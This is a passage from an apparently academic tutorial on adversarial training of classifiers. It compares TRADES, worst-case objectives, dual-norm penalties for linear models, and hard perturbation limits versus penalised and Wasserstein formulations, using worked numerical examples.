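The disagreement term does not include the true label y, so the defender can compute it on unlabelled inputs, which are often plentiful. But TRADES also penalises a perturbation that would correct a mistake. Suppose a model with two possible labels gets 90 of 100 inputs right, and the attacker can change the predicted label on 20 of those 90 and on 4 of the other 10. The model can then make up to 30 errors under attack, the 10 it already made and 20 new ones. Adding the 10 ordinary errors to the 24 possible disagreements gives 34. This sum is an upper limit on the error under attack and may be higher than the true figure.

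Zhang and colleagues prove their bound for two labels and describe the extension to more labels as a heuristic. They measured the effect of the weight on CIFAR-10, with a max-norm budget of 0.031 and an attacker who took 20 gradient steps.

| Weight β | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Raising the weight from 0.1 to 5 increased accuracy under attack by 24 percentage points but reduced accuracy without an attack by about 10. On handwritten digits with a budget of 0.1, the same increase lowered accuracy without an attack by only a quarter of a point. A larger network with β = 6 reached 84.9% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 56.6% under attack, compared with 87.3% and 47.0% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. A more thorough search for perturbations could only have lowered the figures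 under attack.

These were leading results in 2019, and researchers still use the method as a baseline. *SORA* (2026) compares a newer training method with TRADES at β = 6, and *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (2026) uses the disagreement term and cross-entropy together to generate perturbations.

Some loss of accuracy can be unavoidable. In an example by Zhang and colleagues, the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates between bands of width ε. A classifier that follows the bands makes no errors on unaltered inputs, but an attacker with budget ε can move every input into a neighbouring band and cause an error every time. A classifier that always gives the same label is wrong half the time, with or without the attacker. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018)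 proved that there is also a trade-off between accuracy and robustness in another simple setting.

A more recent result limits how much accuracy the defender has to give up. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, allow the defender any two-label classifier, not just a linear one or a particular network. Under conditions on the data, the decision boundary that is best under attack lies within a constant times √ε of the boundary that is best without an attack, or within a constant times ε if the no-attack boundary is smooth. The bands are consistent with this because they narrow as ε shrinks, whereas the theorem keeps the data fixed. A real network has limited capacity, so it may lose more accuracy than the theorem suggests.

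### From one input to a whole dataset

The robust objective takes a separate maximum for each input and then averages. An attacker's strategy for a whole dataset is a function that assigns an allowed perturbation δ(x, y) to every labelled input, and its success is the average loss over all of them. The reduction therefore also needs the equality

max over functions δ(·) of E[ℓ(θ, x + δ(x, y), y)] = E[max_δ ℓ(θ, x + δ, y)].

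The left side cannot exceed the right, because whichever function the attacker picks, the loss on each input is at most that input's maximum. It cannot be smaller, because the attacker can pick a function that chooses the perturbation with the highest loss for every input. Suppose perturbations a and b give losses of 0.2 and 0.9 on one input and 0.7 and 0.3 on another. The four possible functions have average losses of 0.45 (a for both), 0.25 (a, then b), 0.80 (b, then a) and 0.60 (b for both). The largest, 0.80, is the average of the separate maxima, 0.9 and 0.7.

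The argument works because the choice made for one input does not restrict the choice for any other. Choosing at random would not help the attacker, since an average of several losses cannot exceed the largest of them. *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning* (2018) states this equality as one between the worst-case loss on the data and the ordinary loss on a new dataset in which the attacker has moved every input to its worst position. A defender can therefore reuse ordinary training code once the perturbed inputs are available, although the worst positions change whenever θ does.

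For a finite training set, the equality holds if each maximum exists. If the inputs come from a continuous distribution, the worst loss and the attacker's choice of δ must also be measurable functions of x, meaning that they vary regularly enough for the average loss to be defined. This condition holds when the loss is continuous in the network's inputs and Δ is a norm ball that includes its surface.

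When the loss counts errors and the classifier may be any function, the defender's expected penalty may be undefined. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, extend the region of inputs that receive a given label by ε in every direction to find the inputs that an attacker could push into it. The extended region can be so irregular that it has no defined probability under the usual definition of measurability, even when the original region had one. They show that a somewhat broader definition solves the problem in ordinary Euclidean space. Morris and colleagues make the problem easier to handle by allowing only perturbations strictly smaller than ε.

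Several recent papers let the attacker choose a new distribution of inputs. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) sets the attacker's cost to zero if every input stays within a distance ε of its original position, and to infinity otherwise. It argues informally that this game reduces to the average of separate maxima, and notes that a rigorous proof must address measurability. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (Kim and Kwon, 2026) also warns that the per-input formula lacks rigour when the defender may use any measurable classifier. For a loss that counts errors, it reports that both versions have the same minimax value and share an optimal classifier. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) proves that a worst-case assignment of perturbations also exists when the attacker's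 cost depends on the distance moved.

### The linear case

With a linear classifier, the defender can calculate the maximum exactly. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let the margin be m = y(w·x + b), where w·x is the weighted sum of the inputs. The margin is positive when the classifier is right. The logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two labels, is ln(1 + e^(−m)). This loss falls as the margin rises, so the attacker looks for the perturbation that lowers the margin most.

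With w = (2, −1), b = 0, x = (1, 0.5) and y = +1, the margin is 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5 and the loss is 0.201. A perturbation (δ₁, δ₂) of the inputs changes the margin by 2δ₁ − δ₂. If the budget is 0.25 in the max norm, the lowest margin occurs at one of the four corners of the allowed square.

| Perturbation | Change in margin | New margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.25, −0.25) | +0.75 | 2.25 | 0.100 |
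| (0.25, 0.25) | +0.25 | 1.75 | 0.160 |
| (−0.25, −0.25) | −0.25 | 1.25 | 0.252 |
| (−0.25, 0.25) | −0.75 | 0.75 | 0.387 |

The worst perturbation lowers the input coordinate with the positive weight and raises the one with the negative weight. It halves the margin to 0.75 and raises the loss from 0.201 to 0.387, so this input contributes 0.186 to P.

For any norm, the most that a perturbation of size ε can take off the margin is ε‖w‖∗, where

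‖w‖∗ = max of w·u over all u with ‖u‖ ≤ 1.

Huang and colleagues use this quantity, the dual norm of w, to find the worst perturbation for each type of budget. The rule follows from writing δ = −yεu. Since y² = 1, the margin changes by yw·δ = −εw·u, so the attacker makes w·u as large as the norm allows. The same weights and a budget of 0.25 give these results for the three common norms.

| Norm of the perturbation | Dual norm of w | Worst perturbation | New margin | Loss |
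|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max norm | \|2\| + \|−1\| = 3 | (−0.25, 0.25) | 0.75 | 0.387 |
| Euclidean | √5 = 2.24 | (−0.224, 0.112) | 0.94 | 0.329 |
| ℓ1 | larger of 2 and 1 = 2 | (−0.25, 0) | 1.00 | 0.313 |

The robust objective for logistic regression is therefore

E[ln(1 + exp(ε‖w‖∗ − y(w·x + b)))].

The maximum over inputs has become a penalty on the weights, which the defender can minimise without searching for perturbations. Goodfellow and colleagues' printed formula also multiplies the norm by y, which is correct for y = +1 but would make the attack reduce the loss for y = −1. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) gives the worst max-norm input as x − εy·sign(w), which leads to the right sign for both labels.

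Dividing the margin by the dual norm gives the budget at which the attacker reaches the decision boundary. In the max norm this is 1.5/3 = 0.5, so no smaller perturbation can change the label of this input. Doubling all the weights would double both the margin and the attacker's effect on it, so the critical budget would stay at 0.5. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, then applied the exact worst perturbation with a budget of 0.25, which raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

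Weight decay, a common way to keep a model simple, also penalises large weights, but it adds the penalty to the loss, whereas the attack subtracts it from the margin. In the example, weight decay with the same coefficient would add ε‖w‖₁ = 0.75 to the loss of every input. The attack adds 0.186 to the loss at a margin of 1.5 and only 0.003 at a margin of 6, where the classifier is so confident that reducing the margin by 0.75 barely changes the loss. At a margin of −5, where the classifier is badly wrong, the attack adds 0.746, nearly as much as weight decay.

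Weight decay can therefore greatly overstate what an attacker can do. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on digits, perturbations with a budget of 0.25 gave good results, but an ℓ1 weight penalty on the first layer with a coefficient of only 0.0025 was too strong and left the network with an error above 5% on its training data.

A deep network has no such closed formula, since the effect of changing one pixel depends on the others. *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* (Bungert, García Trillos and Murray, 2021) proves a similar result for two-label classifiers with decision regions of any shape. Minimising the worst-case error is equivalent to minimising the ordinary error plus a penalty on a kind of perimeter of the decision region, weighted by the data nearby. A winding boundary that passes close to many inputs incurs a larger penalty than a straight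 one, because the attacker can push more inputs across it.

### Attackers the reduction does not fit

For any rule that determines the attacker's response δ*, adding the ordinary loss to P gives E[ℓ(θ, x + δ*, y)], because the ordinary loss cancels. The reduction fails when this average differs from the robust objective, which happens if the attacker cannot choose, or does not want, the most damaging perturbation for each input.

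Some attackers have to use the same perturbation for every input. A sticker on a camera lens, for example, covers the same part of every picture. Such an attacker obtains max_δ E[ℓ(θ, x + δ, y)], with the maximum outside the average, which can be much smaller than the robust objective.

The linear classifier above has a margin of 1.5 on its original input and also on a second input, (−1, −0.5), with label −1. With separate perturbations, the attacker adds (−0.25, 0.25) to the first and (0.25, −0.25) to the second, and the average loss rises from 0.201 to 0.387. If the attacker must use the same perturbation for both and chooses (−0.25, 0.25), the first margin falls to 0.75 but the second rises to 2.25. The losses are then 0.387 and 0.100, with an average of 0.244, and no shared perturbation in the allowed square raises the average further. Most of the damage disappears because the perturbation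 that increases the loss on one label reduces it on the other. A defender who minimises the robust objective prepares for the average loss of 0.387 and may give up accuracy on unaltered inputs to do so.

An attacker with a single budget for the whole dataset also falls short of the robust objective. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, studied linear classifiers with the hinge loss, max(1 − m, 0), which is zero once the margin m reaches 1. Suppose two inputs have margins of 0.5 and 2, and therefore losses of 0.5 and 0. With the weights used above, each unit of max-norm perturbation lowers a margin by 3. If the attacker can perturb each input by 0.5, the margins fall to −1 and 0.5, and the losses add up to 2.5. If the two perturbations can total only 0.5, the attacker does best by using all of it on the first input, which brings the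 total loss to 2. Perturbing the second input would not increase its loss until its margin fell below 1.

Xu and colleagues prove that if the attacker has a total budget B shared across the training inputs, and no linear classifier separates the training data perfectly, the worst sum of hinge losses is the ordinary sum plus B‖w‖∗. The condition on the data ensures that there is always an input on which the whole budget takes full effect. The penalty on the weights is now outside the loss, as in weight decay. Ordinary support vector machines, which add such a penalty to keep the classifier simple, therefore already minimise the worst case against this attacker. Shaham and colleagues mention a similar result for least-squares regression, where a joint limit on the changes to all the data adds a multiple of the coefficients' norm to the error.

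An attacker who cannot see θ may compute perturbations on a substitute model and use them against the real one. In the linear example, an attacker who believes that the weights are (1, 1) would choose the perturbation (−0.25, −0.25), which raises the real model's loss to only 0.252. Zhang and colleagues tested this kind of attack on a TRADES network trained with β = 1, which had 88.6% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures. Perturbations computed on an ordinary network reduced its accuracy only to 87.6%, while those computed on a network trained for robustness by the method of Mądry and colleagues reduced it to 70.1%. Perturbations computed on the TRADES network itself reduced it to 49.1%.

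The maximum also changes if the attacker gains from particular wrong labels or incurs a penalty proportional to the size of the perturbation. As long as their perturbations stay within Δ, none of these attackers does more damage than the robust objective assumes. A defender who minimises that objective is therefore safe against them, but may lose accuracy by guarding against attacks that no one makes.

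An incomplete search for the maximum errs in the opposite direction. The defender underestimates the penalty P and finds out only when someone uses a stronger attack. If the defender's search had stopped at (−0.25, −0.25) in the linear example, the defender would have estimated a worst-case loss of 0.252, when an attacker could cause 0.387. Training on a smooth surrogate loss can add to the problem, because the perturbation that raises the surrogate most does not always cause an error. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) argues that this mismatch produces weak attacks during training.

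## Choosing between a hard limit and a price on perturbations

In the robust objective, every perturbation of size up to ε is free for the attacker and anything larger is impossible. A spammer who pays for each added word faces no such limit, but stops when further words cost more than they gain. A defender can build this into training by letting the attacker choose any perturbation and subtracting its cost from the loss:

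E[max_δ (ℓ(θ, x + δ, y) − λc(δ))].

This is the penalised minimax objective, where λ sets the penalty on perturbations. Raising λ weakens the attack, as does lowering the budget ε, but the two are not interchangeable because they lead to different attacks.

### The hard limit as an infinite penalty

Let c(δ) be zero inside Δ and infinite outside it. For any positive λ, a perturbation in Δ then has no penalty, and one outside Δ has a payoff of minus infinity, which is worse than leaving the input unchanged. The attacker therefore maximises the loss over Δ, and the penalised minimax objective equals the robust objective.

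Infinite costs can express other prohibitions. García Trillos and García Trillos put an infinite cost on changing an input's true label. An infinite cost on changing any pixel outside a small patch describes an attacker who can only place a sticker. A defender can also combine a finite cost with a hard limit, for example to model a spammer whose cost rises with each word and who cannot exceed a maximum length.

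A finite penalty can come as close to the hard limit as the defender likes. Kim and Kwon use (‖δ‖/ε)^p with p above 1. If ε is 0.25, the penalties for perturbations of size 0.2 and 0.3 are 0.64 and 1.44 at p = 2, 0.11 and 6.2 at p = 10, and 0.00001 and about 9,100 at p = 50. The penalty for a perturbation of size exactly ε is 1 at every p, so as p grows, the penalty approaches the hard limit everywhere except on the surface of the ball of radius ε.

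### The same price, different distances

A linear loss shows what a price does. Let ℓ = −y w·(x + δ), which is minus the margin of a linear classifier without a constant term, and let the attacker pay (λ/2)‖δ‖² in the Euclidean norm. The attacker maximises −y w·δ − (λ/2)‖δ‖². The gradient of this expression is −yw − λδ, which is zero at

δ* = −yw/λ.

With w = (2, −1), y = +1 and λ = 10, the attacker moves the input by (−0.2, 0.1). This raises the loss by 0.5 and incurs a penalty of 5 × (0.04 + 0.01) = 0.25, so the attacker's net gain is 0.25.

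With a price on perturbations, the attacker moves twice as far if the defender doubles the weights. With a hard limit of 0.224, the size of the attacker's move before the doubling, the distance stays the same.

| Weights | Size of move, λ = 10 | Rise in loss, λ = 10 | Size of move, ε = 0.224 | Rise in loss, ε = 0.224 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −1) | 0.224 | 0.5 | 0.224 | 0.5 |
| (4, −2) | 0.447 | 2.0 | 0.224 | 1.0 |

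To match a hard limit of ε, the price λ would have to be ‖w‖/ε, which is 10 for the first model and 20 for the second. The weights change throughout training, so if the defender fixes λ, the size of the attacker's perturbations keeps changing too.

The two models in the table give every input the same label, since doubling the weights only doubles the scores. With a price on perturbations, however, scaling up the weights makes the attacker move the input further, and a large enough factor lets the attack reach the decision boundary. The input x = (1, 0.5) lies 0.671 from the boundary. At λ = 10, the attacker moves it by 0.224 against the original weights and does not reach the boundary. If the defender triples the weights to (6, −3), the attacker moves it by (−0.6, 0.3), exactly onto the boundary.

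Neural networks show the same effect. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, attacked several digit classifiers at the same λ. The attacks moved the inputs by average squared distances that differed by orders of magnitude between classifiers trained in different ways. Comparing two models' losses at the same λ therefore means comparing attacks of different sizes.

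With a curved loss, the distance also varies between inputs to the same model. The logistic loss, for example, is nearly flat where the classifier is confidently right. With this loss, w = (2, −1) and λ = 10, the attacker's best moves are as follows.

| Margin before the attack | Size of move |
|---|---|
| 6 (confidently right) | 0.0006 |
| 1.5 (right) | 0.044 |
| −5 (badly wrong) | 0.223 |

This attacker makes the largest changes to inputs that the model already gets wrong, where they cause no new errors. An attacker under a hard limit moves all three inputs by ε, so it at least uses its full budget where a label could change.

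These examples bear on a step taken by Brückner and Scheffer. In the version of their spam game where the sender wants to maximise the filter's loss, each message is chosen to maximise the loss minus a price on the squared distance moved. They then give what they call an equivalent formulation, in which the price disappears and the sender maximises the loss over a restricted set of messages. If all messages have equal weight, this set contains the perturbations with

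1 = (ρ′/2)‖δ‖²,

where ρ′ is a new parameter. The sender must move exactly √(2/ρ′).

For one message and one fixed filter, a suitable ρ′ exists. Suppose δ* is the best perturbation under the price. The price reduces the payoff of any perturbation of the same size or smaller by no more than it reduces that of δ*. If such a perturbation caused a higher loss, it would therefore also have a higher payoff, and δ* would not be the best. So δ* also maximises the loss among all perturbations up to its size. But that size depends on the filter. In the linear example, ρ′ has to be 40 for the weights (2, −1) and 10 for (4, −2), although the price is 10 in both cases. If ρ′ stays fixed while the defender trains, the two formulations are different problems and can lead to different filters.

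The equality constraint is harmless for a linear filter because the loss keeps rising as the attacker moves further in the worst direction. In a deep network, the loss may peak inside the ball, and an attacker restricted to the surface would miss that peak.

Even when the model is fixed, there may not be a price that leads the attacker to the same perturbation as a given limit. Suppose the attacker can leave an input alone, move it by 0.1 to raise the loss by 0.1, or move it by 0.2 to raise the loss by 0.6. With a limit of 0.1, the attacker takes the small step. With a price of λ per unit of distance, the small step is worth taking only if λ is at most 1, and it beats the large step only if λ is at least 5, so no price makes the attacker choose it.

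### Limiting the average movement

A fixed price corresponds to a budget if the budget applies to the data as a whole. The attacker can then replace the data distribution P₀ with any distribution P, as long as the average cost of moving the inputs is at most ρ. The Wasserstein distance W(P₀, P) is the lowest average cost of turning P₀ into P. Choosing a model for the worst distribution within distance ρ of P₀ is a form of distributionally robust optimisation.

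Duality turns this problem about whole distributions into one about single inputs. When the loss and the cost are continuous, the formula that Sinha and colleagues use is

max over P with W(P₀, P) ≤ ρ of E_P[ℓ(θ, x, y)] = min_{λ ≥ 0} {λρ + E[max_δ (ℓ(θ, x + δ, y) − λc(δ))]}.

The average on the right is over the original data. The left side cannot exceed the right. For any attack whose average cost is at most ρ, and any λ ≥ 0, adding λ times the unused budget to the average loss cannot decrease it, and the result equals λρ plus the average of ℓ − λc. Replacing each perturbation by the one that maximises ℓ − λc cannot decrease this sum. The harder part of the theorem is that some λ makes the two sides equal.

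For example, suppose the attacker with three options has many such inputs and may move them by at most 0.1 on average. The attacker can move half of them by 0.2 and leave the rest alone, which raises the average loss by 0.3. Moving every input by 0.1 would raise it by only 0.1. At a price of 3, the large step costs as much as it gains, 0.6, so the maximum of gain minus cost is zero, and the right side of the formula also gives 3 × 0.1 + 0 = 0.3. An average limit thus allows stronger attacks than the same limit on every input, because the attacker can move some inputs less and others more.

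In the formula, λ changes with the model. For the linear loss with c(δ) = ½‖δ‖² and ρ = 0.025, the best λ is ‖w‖/√(2ρ), which is 10 for the weights (2, −1) and 20 for (4, −2). The loss then rises by 0.5 and 1.0 respectively, the same as under the hard limit of 0.224. Sinha and colleagues instead fix λ, train on the penalised minimax objective, and measure afterwards how far the attacker moved the data.

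A price on perturbations can still give a bound on the loss under a hard limit. If every perturbation costs at most ρ, the average cost is also at most ρ, so the right side of the duality formula bounds the robust objective. Any λ gives a valid bound, but a poorly chosen λ gives a loose one. For the weights (4, −2), λ = 10 bounds the rise in loss by 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, and λ = 20 gives the exact value of 1.0.

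### When the worst perturbation is easy to find

A price is attractive mainly because it can make the attacker's problem easy to solve. Inside a norm ball, a network's loss may have many separate peaks, and an attacker who climbs the gradient may stop at a low one. A price subtracts from the loss a penalty that curves upwards in every direction. If the penalty curves strongly enough, only one peak remains, and gradient steps lead to it from any starting point.

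Sinha and colleagues state the condition in terms of L, a bound on how fast the loss's gradient changes with the input. If c(δ) = ½‖δ‖², the attacker's payoff is strongly concave, and so has a single peak, whenever λ is greater than L. For the logistic loss of a linear classifier, L is ‖w‖²/4. This is 1.25 for w = (2, −1), so λ = 10 is more than enough. With weights four times as large, L is 20, and λ = 10 is too low to guarantee strong concavity.

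The condition fails for strong attacks because they require a low penalty. Suppose that near an input, moving a distance δ along a line raises the loss by δ + 2δ², so L = 4. With a penalty of (λ/2)δ², the attacker's best distance is 1/(λ − 4), which is 0.17 at λ = 10 and 1 at λ = 5. When λ is below 4, the attacker gains more with every further step. A real loss eventually stops curving upward like this, but there may then be several peaks, and the attacker's search is not guaranteed to find the highest. The certificate also fails, because it relies on the true maximum.

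In Sinha and colleagues' main experiment with handwritten digits, the attacker's payoff was strongly concave at 98% of the training pictures. When they halved the price, strong concavity failed at over 10% of them. Against small perturbations, their method matched or outperformed the other training methods they tested, but networks trained in the usual way with a max-norm limit did better against large ones. Sinha and colleagues accept that at low prices their method is a heuristic like the others.

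The method also requires the loss to be smooth in the input. This rules out networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), the common components that replace negative numbers with zero, because their gradient jumps at a kink and so no finite L exists. Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst perturbation for such networks is NP-hard, and they use a smooth substitute for the ReLU. The cost must also curve in every direction. The squared max norm does not, because it depends only on the largest change, so the guarantee does not cover the max-norm attacks studied in most image research.

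### Risk minus transport cost

Recent theory treats the hard limit and the price as two cases of one game. García Trillos and García Trillos write it as

min over classifiers f, max over distributions P of R(P, f) − C(P₀, P),

where R is the average loss on the altered data and C is the lowest total cost of moving the data from P₀ to P. The zero-or-infinite cost gives the robust objective, and a finite cost gives the penalised one. To obtain exact results, they let the defender use any measurable classifier. Their values are therefore lower bounds on what a real network can achieve.

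The attacker's cost function also affects which classifiers are optimal. If the attacker's cost is 10 per unit of distance and the loss is cross-entropy, their result implies that there is an optimal classifier whose probabilities change by at most 10 per unit of distance. Moving an input by 0.01 then changes each probability by at most 0.1. Under a hard limit, the objective doesn't depend on the classifier's outputs at points further than ε from all the data, so there may be many optimal classifiers that differ there.

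Kim and Kwon found another drawback of the hard limit. They place three classes, each with a third of the data, at the points (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and allow moves of up to 1 in the ℓ1 norm. The attacker can move all three to the origin, where the defender can only guess and is wrong two-thirds of the time. If the third point starts at (−1.001, 0) instead, the attacker can no longer make it coincide with either of the others, and the lowest error the defender can achieve drops to one-third. A smaller shift would have the same effect. Since training data only approximate the true distribution, such jumps make it hard to infer the true risk from a sample.

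With smooth penalties such as (‖δ‖/ε)^p, the jumps disappear. Kim and Kwon bound how much worse a classifier computed from n samples can be than the best one. In d ≥ 3 dimensions, their bound shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d). Halving it therefore takes 2^d times as much data, which is 8 times as much in three dimensions but infeasible for images with thousands of pixels. The rate improves if the data lie close to a set of much lower dimension.

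### Paying per input or per distance

*Randomization matters* (Pinot, Ettedgui et al., 2020) combines a hard limit with a price. The classifier has two labels, the loss counts errors, and the attacker can move each input by at most ε. Without a penalty, the attacker has no reason not to move inputs that are already misclassified or impossible to flip. Pinot and colleagues add one of two penalties to discourage this, and prove that the resulting game has no equilibrium without randomisation.

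The mass penalty is λ times the share of inputs that the attacker moves, regardless of how far it moves them. It represents a limit on the number of queries the attacker can send. The norm penalty is λ times the average distance moved. In both cases λ is between 0 and 1, and the proof for the norm penalty also assumes ε is at most 1.

The attacker's best response follows from considering each input separately.

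- If the classifier is already wrong, the attacker has the full gain of 1 and would only lose by paying for a move.
- If the classifier is right and no point within ε has a different label, a move would cost something and gain nothing.
- If the classifier is right and the decision boundary is within reach, flipping the label gains 1 and costs less than 1, so the attacker does it.

The penalties differ only in where the attacker moves the inputs worth moving. Under the mass penalty, any misclassified point within ε is equally good. Under the norm penalty, the attacker picks the nearest point on the boundary, which counts as an error in this model. For the linear classifier with w = (2, −1) and the input (1, 0.5), the nearest boundary point is (0.4, 0.8), at a distance of 0.671, which is within ε = 0.8. With λ = 0.25, the norm penalty for moving there is 0.25 × 0.671 = 0.17, and the mass penalty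 is 0.25. Pinot and colleagues note that the exact nearest point can be hard to compute for a real network, so an attacker would settle for one slightly beyond the boundary, and the two best responses would often be the same.

The mass penalty leads to a simple identity. Let a be the error on unaltered inputs and r the robust error, which is the share of inputs that are wrong already or that the attacker can flip. The inputs that are already wrong contribute a to the penalised objective. The share r − a is right but can be flipped, and each of these inputs contributes 1 − λ. The rest contribute nothing. The total is

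a + (1 − λ)(r − a) = λa + (1 − λ)r.

If a is 10%, r is 50% and λ is 0.25, the penalised minimax objective is 40%. The classifier's error under attack is still 50%, because the attacker flips every input it can. The difference of 10 percentage points is the attacker's penalty, which does not reduce the defender's loss.

The difference can change which model looks better. Suppose a second classifier has an error of 25% on unaltered inputs and 47% under attack. Its penalised objective is 0.25 × 25 + 0.75 × 47 = 41.5%. A defender who minimises that objective would prefer the first classifier, even though this attacker causes fewer errors against the second.

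The identity has the same form as the weighted total of ordinary and worst-case loss, with β = 1 − λ, but here β is not the share of inputs attacked, so a mass penalty of 0.25 does not make the attacker skip a quarter of them. The real error stays at r while λ is below 1 and falls to a once λ exceeds 1, because the attacks stop. A fixed penalty per input produces an error between a and r only if some inputs are worth more to the attacker than others, as with card transactions of different amounts.

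Under the norm penalty, the real error is again r, but the objective depends on how far the inputs that can be flipped lie from the boundary. If that distance averages 0.4, the objective is 10% + 40% × (1 − 0.25 × 0.4) = 46%.

### What speaks for each choice

A hard limit gives the clearest guarantee for a single input. If the highest loss within ε stays below ln 2, no allowed perturbation changes the input's predicted label. A price λ gives a looser guarantee that covers perturbations of all sizes. If v is the maximum of ℓ − λc for an input, the loss after any perturbation δ is at most v + λc(δ). For the logistic loss with w = (2, −1), a margin of 1.5 and c(δ) = ½‖δ‖², a price of 10 gives v = 0.21, and the bound stays below ln 2 for perturbations up to size 0.31. A price of 3 extends this to 0.55, while the true distance to the boundary is 0.67. The lower price gives the better guarantee,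 but the price must be high enough for the defender to be sure of having found the maximum.

A price is better for optimisation than a hard limit if the network is smooth, perturbations are measured by Euclidean distance and the attack is weak. Otherwise, the defender has to rely on an imperfect search with either method.

In principle, a price also fits real costs better, since most attackers can go further if they are willing to pay. In Brückner and Scheffer's experiments, the predicted spammer plausibly made fewer changes when the price was higher. At the lowest of five prices, the average spam message gained 14.6 words and lost 17.6, and at a price 256 times higher it gained 0.8 and lost 0.9. But the cost was a squared distance between feature vectors, which they chose for the model without measuring what spammers spend. When they compared filters, they set its weight by cross-validation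 on the training emails. Pinot and colleagues motivate their mass penalty by the cost of queries, but they don't measure that cost either. The darknet prices for bank cards are closer to evidence of what an attacker pays.

Even when prices are known, the defender has to express the attacker's gain in the same units, such as dollars. Doubling the scores of a bank's model can roughly double the cross-entropy on a misclassified transaction, but it does not double the fraudster's profit. If the defender uses cross-entropy and sets λ for convenience in training, the fair way to compare the resulting models is by their errors at a fixed ε, because those errors do not depend on the scale of the scores.

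## Testing whether a zero-sum game gives the same objective

The robust objective and the penalised minimax objective both assume an attacker who wants the defender's loss to be high. Few attackers want that for its own sake, but a defender can still use a zero-sum game if it leads to the same model as a game with the attacker's real payoffs. The defender can often check this from the form of the payoffs before training a model.

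### The test for a defender who commits first

Suppose the defender deploys a model θ and the attacker sees it. For each input, the attacker chooses a best response δ*. If several perturbations tie, we assume that the attacker picks the one that raises the defender's loss most. The defender's real objective is the average loss under these best responses, and it satisfies

E[ℓ(θ, x + δ*, y)] ≤ E[max_δ ℓ(θ, x + δ, y)].

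The two sides are equal exactly when, for every input, some best response of the attacker also maximises the defender's loss.

Since δ* is in Δ, the loss it causes on an input is at most the largest loss that any perturbation in Δ can cause. Averaging over the inputs gives the inequality. The gap between the two sides is the average difference between these two losses. The difference is never negative, so the gap is zero only if the difference is zero on every input, except possibly on a set of inputs with probability zero. The difference is zero on an input exactly when δ* maximises the loss there. Since the attacker breaks ties against the defender, this happens exactly when some best response maximises the loss.

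The defender can replace the real objective with the robust one in training if the two are equal at every model that training might reach. If they are equal at only one model, another model may have a real loss far below its worst-case loss and be the better choice. Equality is not strictly necessary, because two objectives that differ by the same amount at every model are minimized by the same model.

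### Which gains pass the test

If the attacker incurs no penalty for using any perturbation in Δ, the attacker's gain can be any strictly increasing function of the defender's loss without changing the attacker's choice, because such a function ranks the perturbations in the same order. For the panda picture, the three options have losses of 0.41, 0.55 and 0.70, whose squares are 0.17, 0.30 and 0.49, so an attacker who gains the square of the loss still chooses the third option. The function can also differ between inputs. A fraudster may gain a hundred times more from a $2,000 transaction than from a $20 one and still choose the most damaging perturbation for each.

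Rescaling the loss in the attacker's payoff can change the attack if the payoff also includes a penalty for perturbing the input. If a perturbation raises the loss by 0.1 and carries a penalty of 0.15, an attacker who gains the loss leaves the input unchanged, while one who gains twice the loss perturbs it, because the gain of 0.2 exceeds the penalty.

It also disappears when the defender randomises. Suppose the defender tosses a fair coin to choose between two models, and the attacker has to pick a perturbation without seeing the result.

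| Perturbation | Loss, model 1 | Loss, model 2 | Average loss | Average squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| b | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

An attacker who gains the loss picks b, and one who gains its square picks a. Here, only a positive linear rescaling of the gain, which multiplies the loss by a fixed positive number and adds a constant, never changes the attacker's choice. For any other increasing function, there are three losses, low, middle and high, for which the function's value at the middle loss is off the straight line between its values at the other two. An attacker who gains the loss is indifferent between the middle loss for certain and a gamble on the other two with the same average. An attacker who gains the function's value is not, so some slight change to the odds makes the two attackers strictly prefer different options.

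An attacker who must use one perturbation for many inputs, such as a sticker on a camera lens, also averages, but over inputs rather than models. The table describes this attacker if we replace "model 1" and "model 2" with two pictures. The increasing-function rule therefore holds only if the defender deploys a single model and the attacker can perturb each input separately.

### Costs that only one player controls

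In practice, payoffs usually include more than the loss. Suppose the defender minimises ℓ + R(θ), where R(θ) again stands for terms such as regularisation, and the attacker maximises ℓ − λc(δ).

To make the game zero-sum, we have to add R(θ) to the attacker's payoff. If the players move at the same time or the defender moves first, the attacker cannot influence θ, so adding a term that depends only on θ does not change which attack is best. The term could matter only if the attacker committed first, because the defender's choice of θ would then depend on the attack.

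We also have to subtract λc(δ) from the defender's loss. If the players move at the same time, the defender takes the attack as given, so the subtraction lowers every model's loss by the same amount and doesn't change which model is best. The same holds for a randomised attack, because the average of λc(δ) does not depend on θ. Subtracting a term that depends only on δ therefore leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged.

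A defender who goes first, however, influences which perturbation the attacker buys. The zero-sum version then credits the defender with the attacker's spending:

E[max_δ (ℓ(θ, x + δ, y) − λc(δ))] = E[ℓ(θ, x + δ*, y)] − λE[c(δ*)].

The left side is the penalised minimax objective, and the first term on the right is the real objective. They lead to the same model if the attacker's penalty is the same for every model. With a hard limit, for instance, the penalty is always zero. If the penalty varies between models, the zero-sum version favours models that attackers can defeat only by incurring a large penalty.

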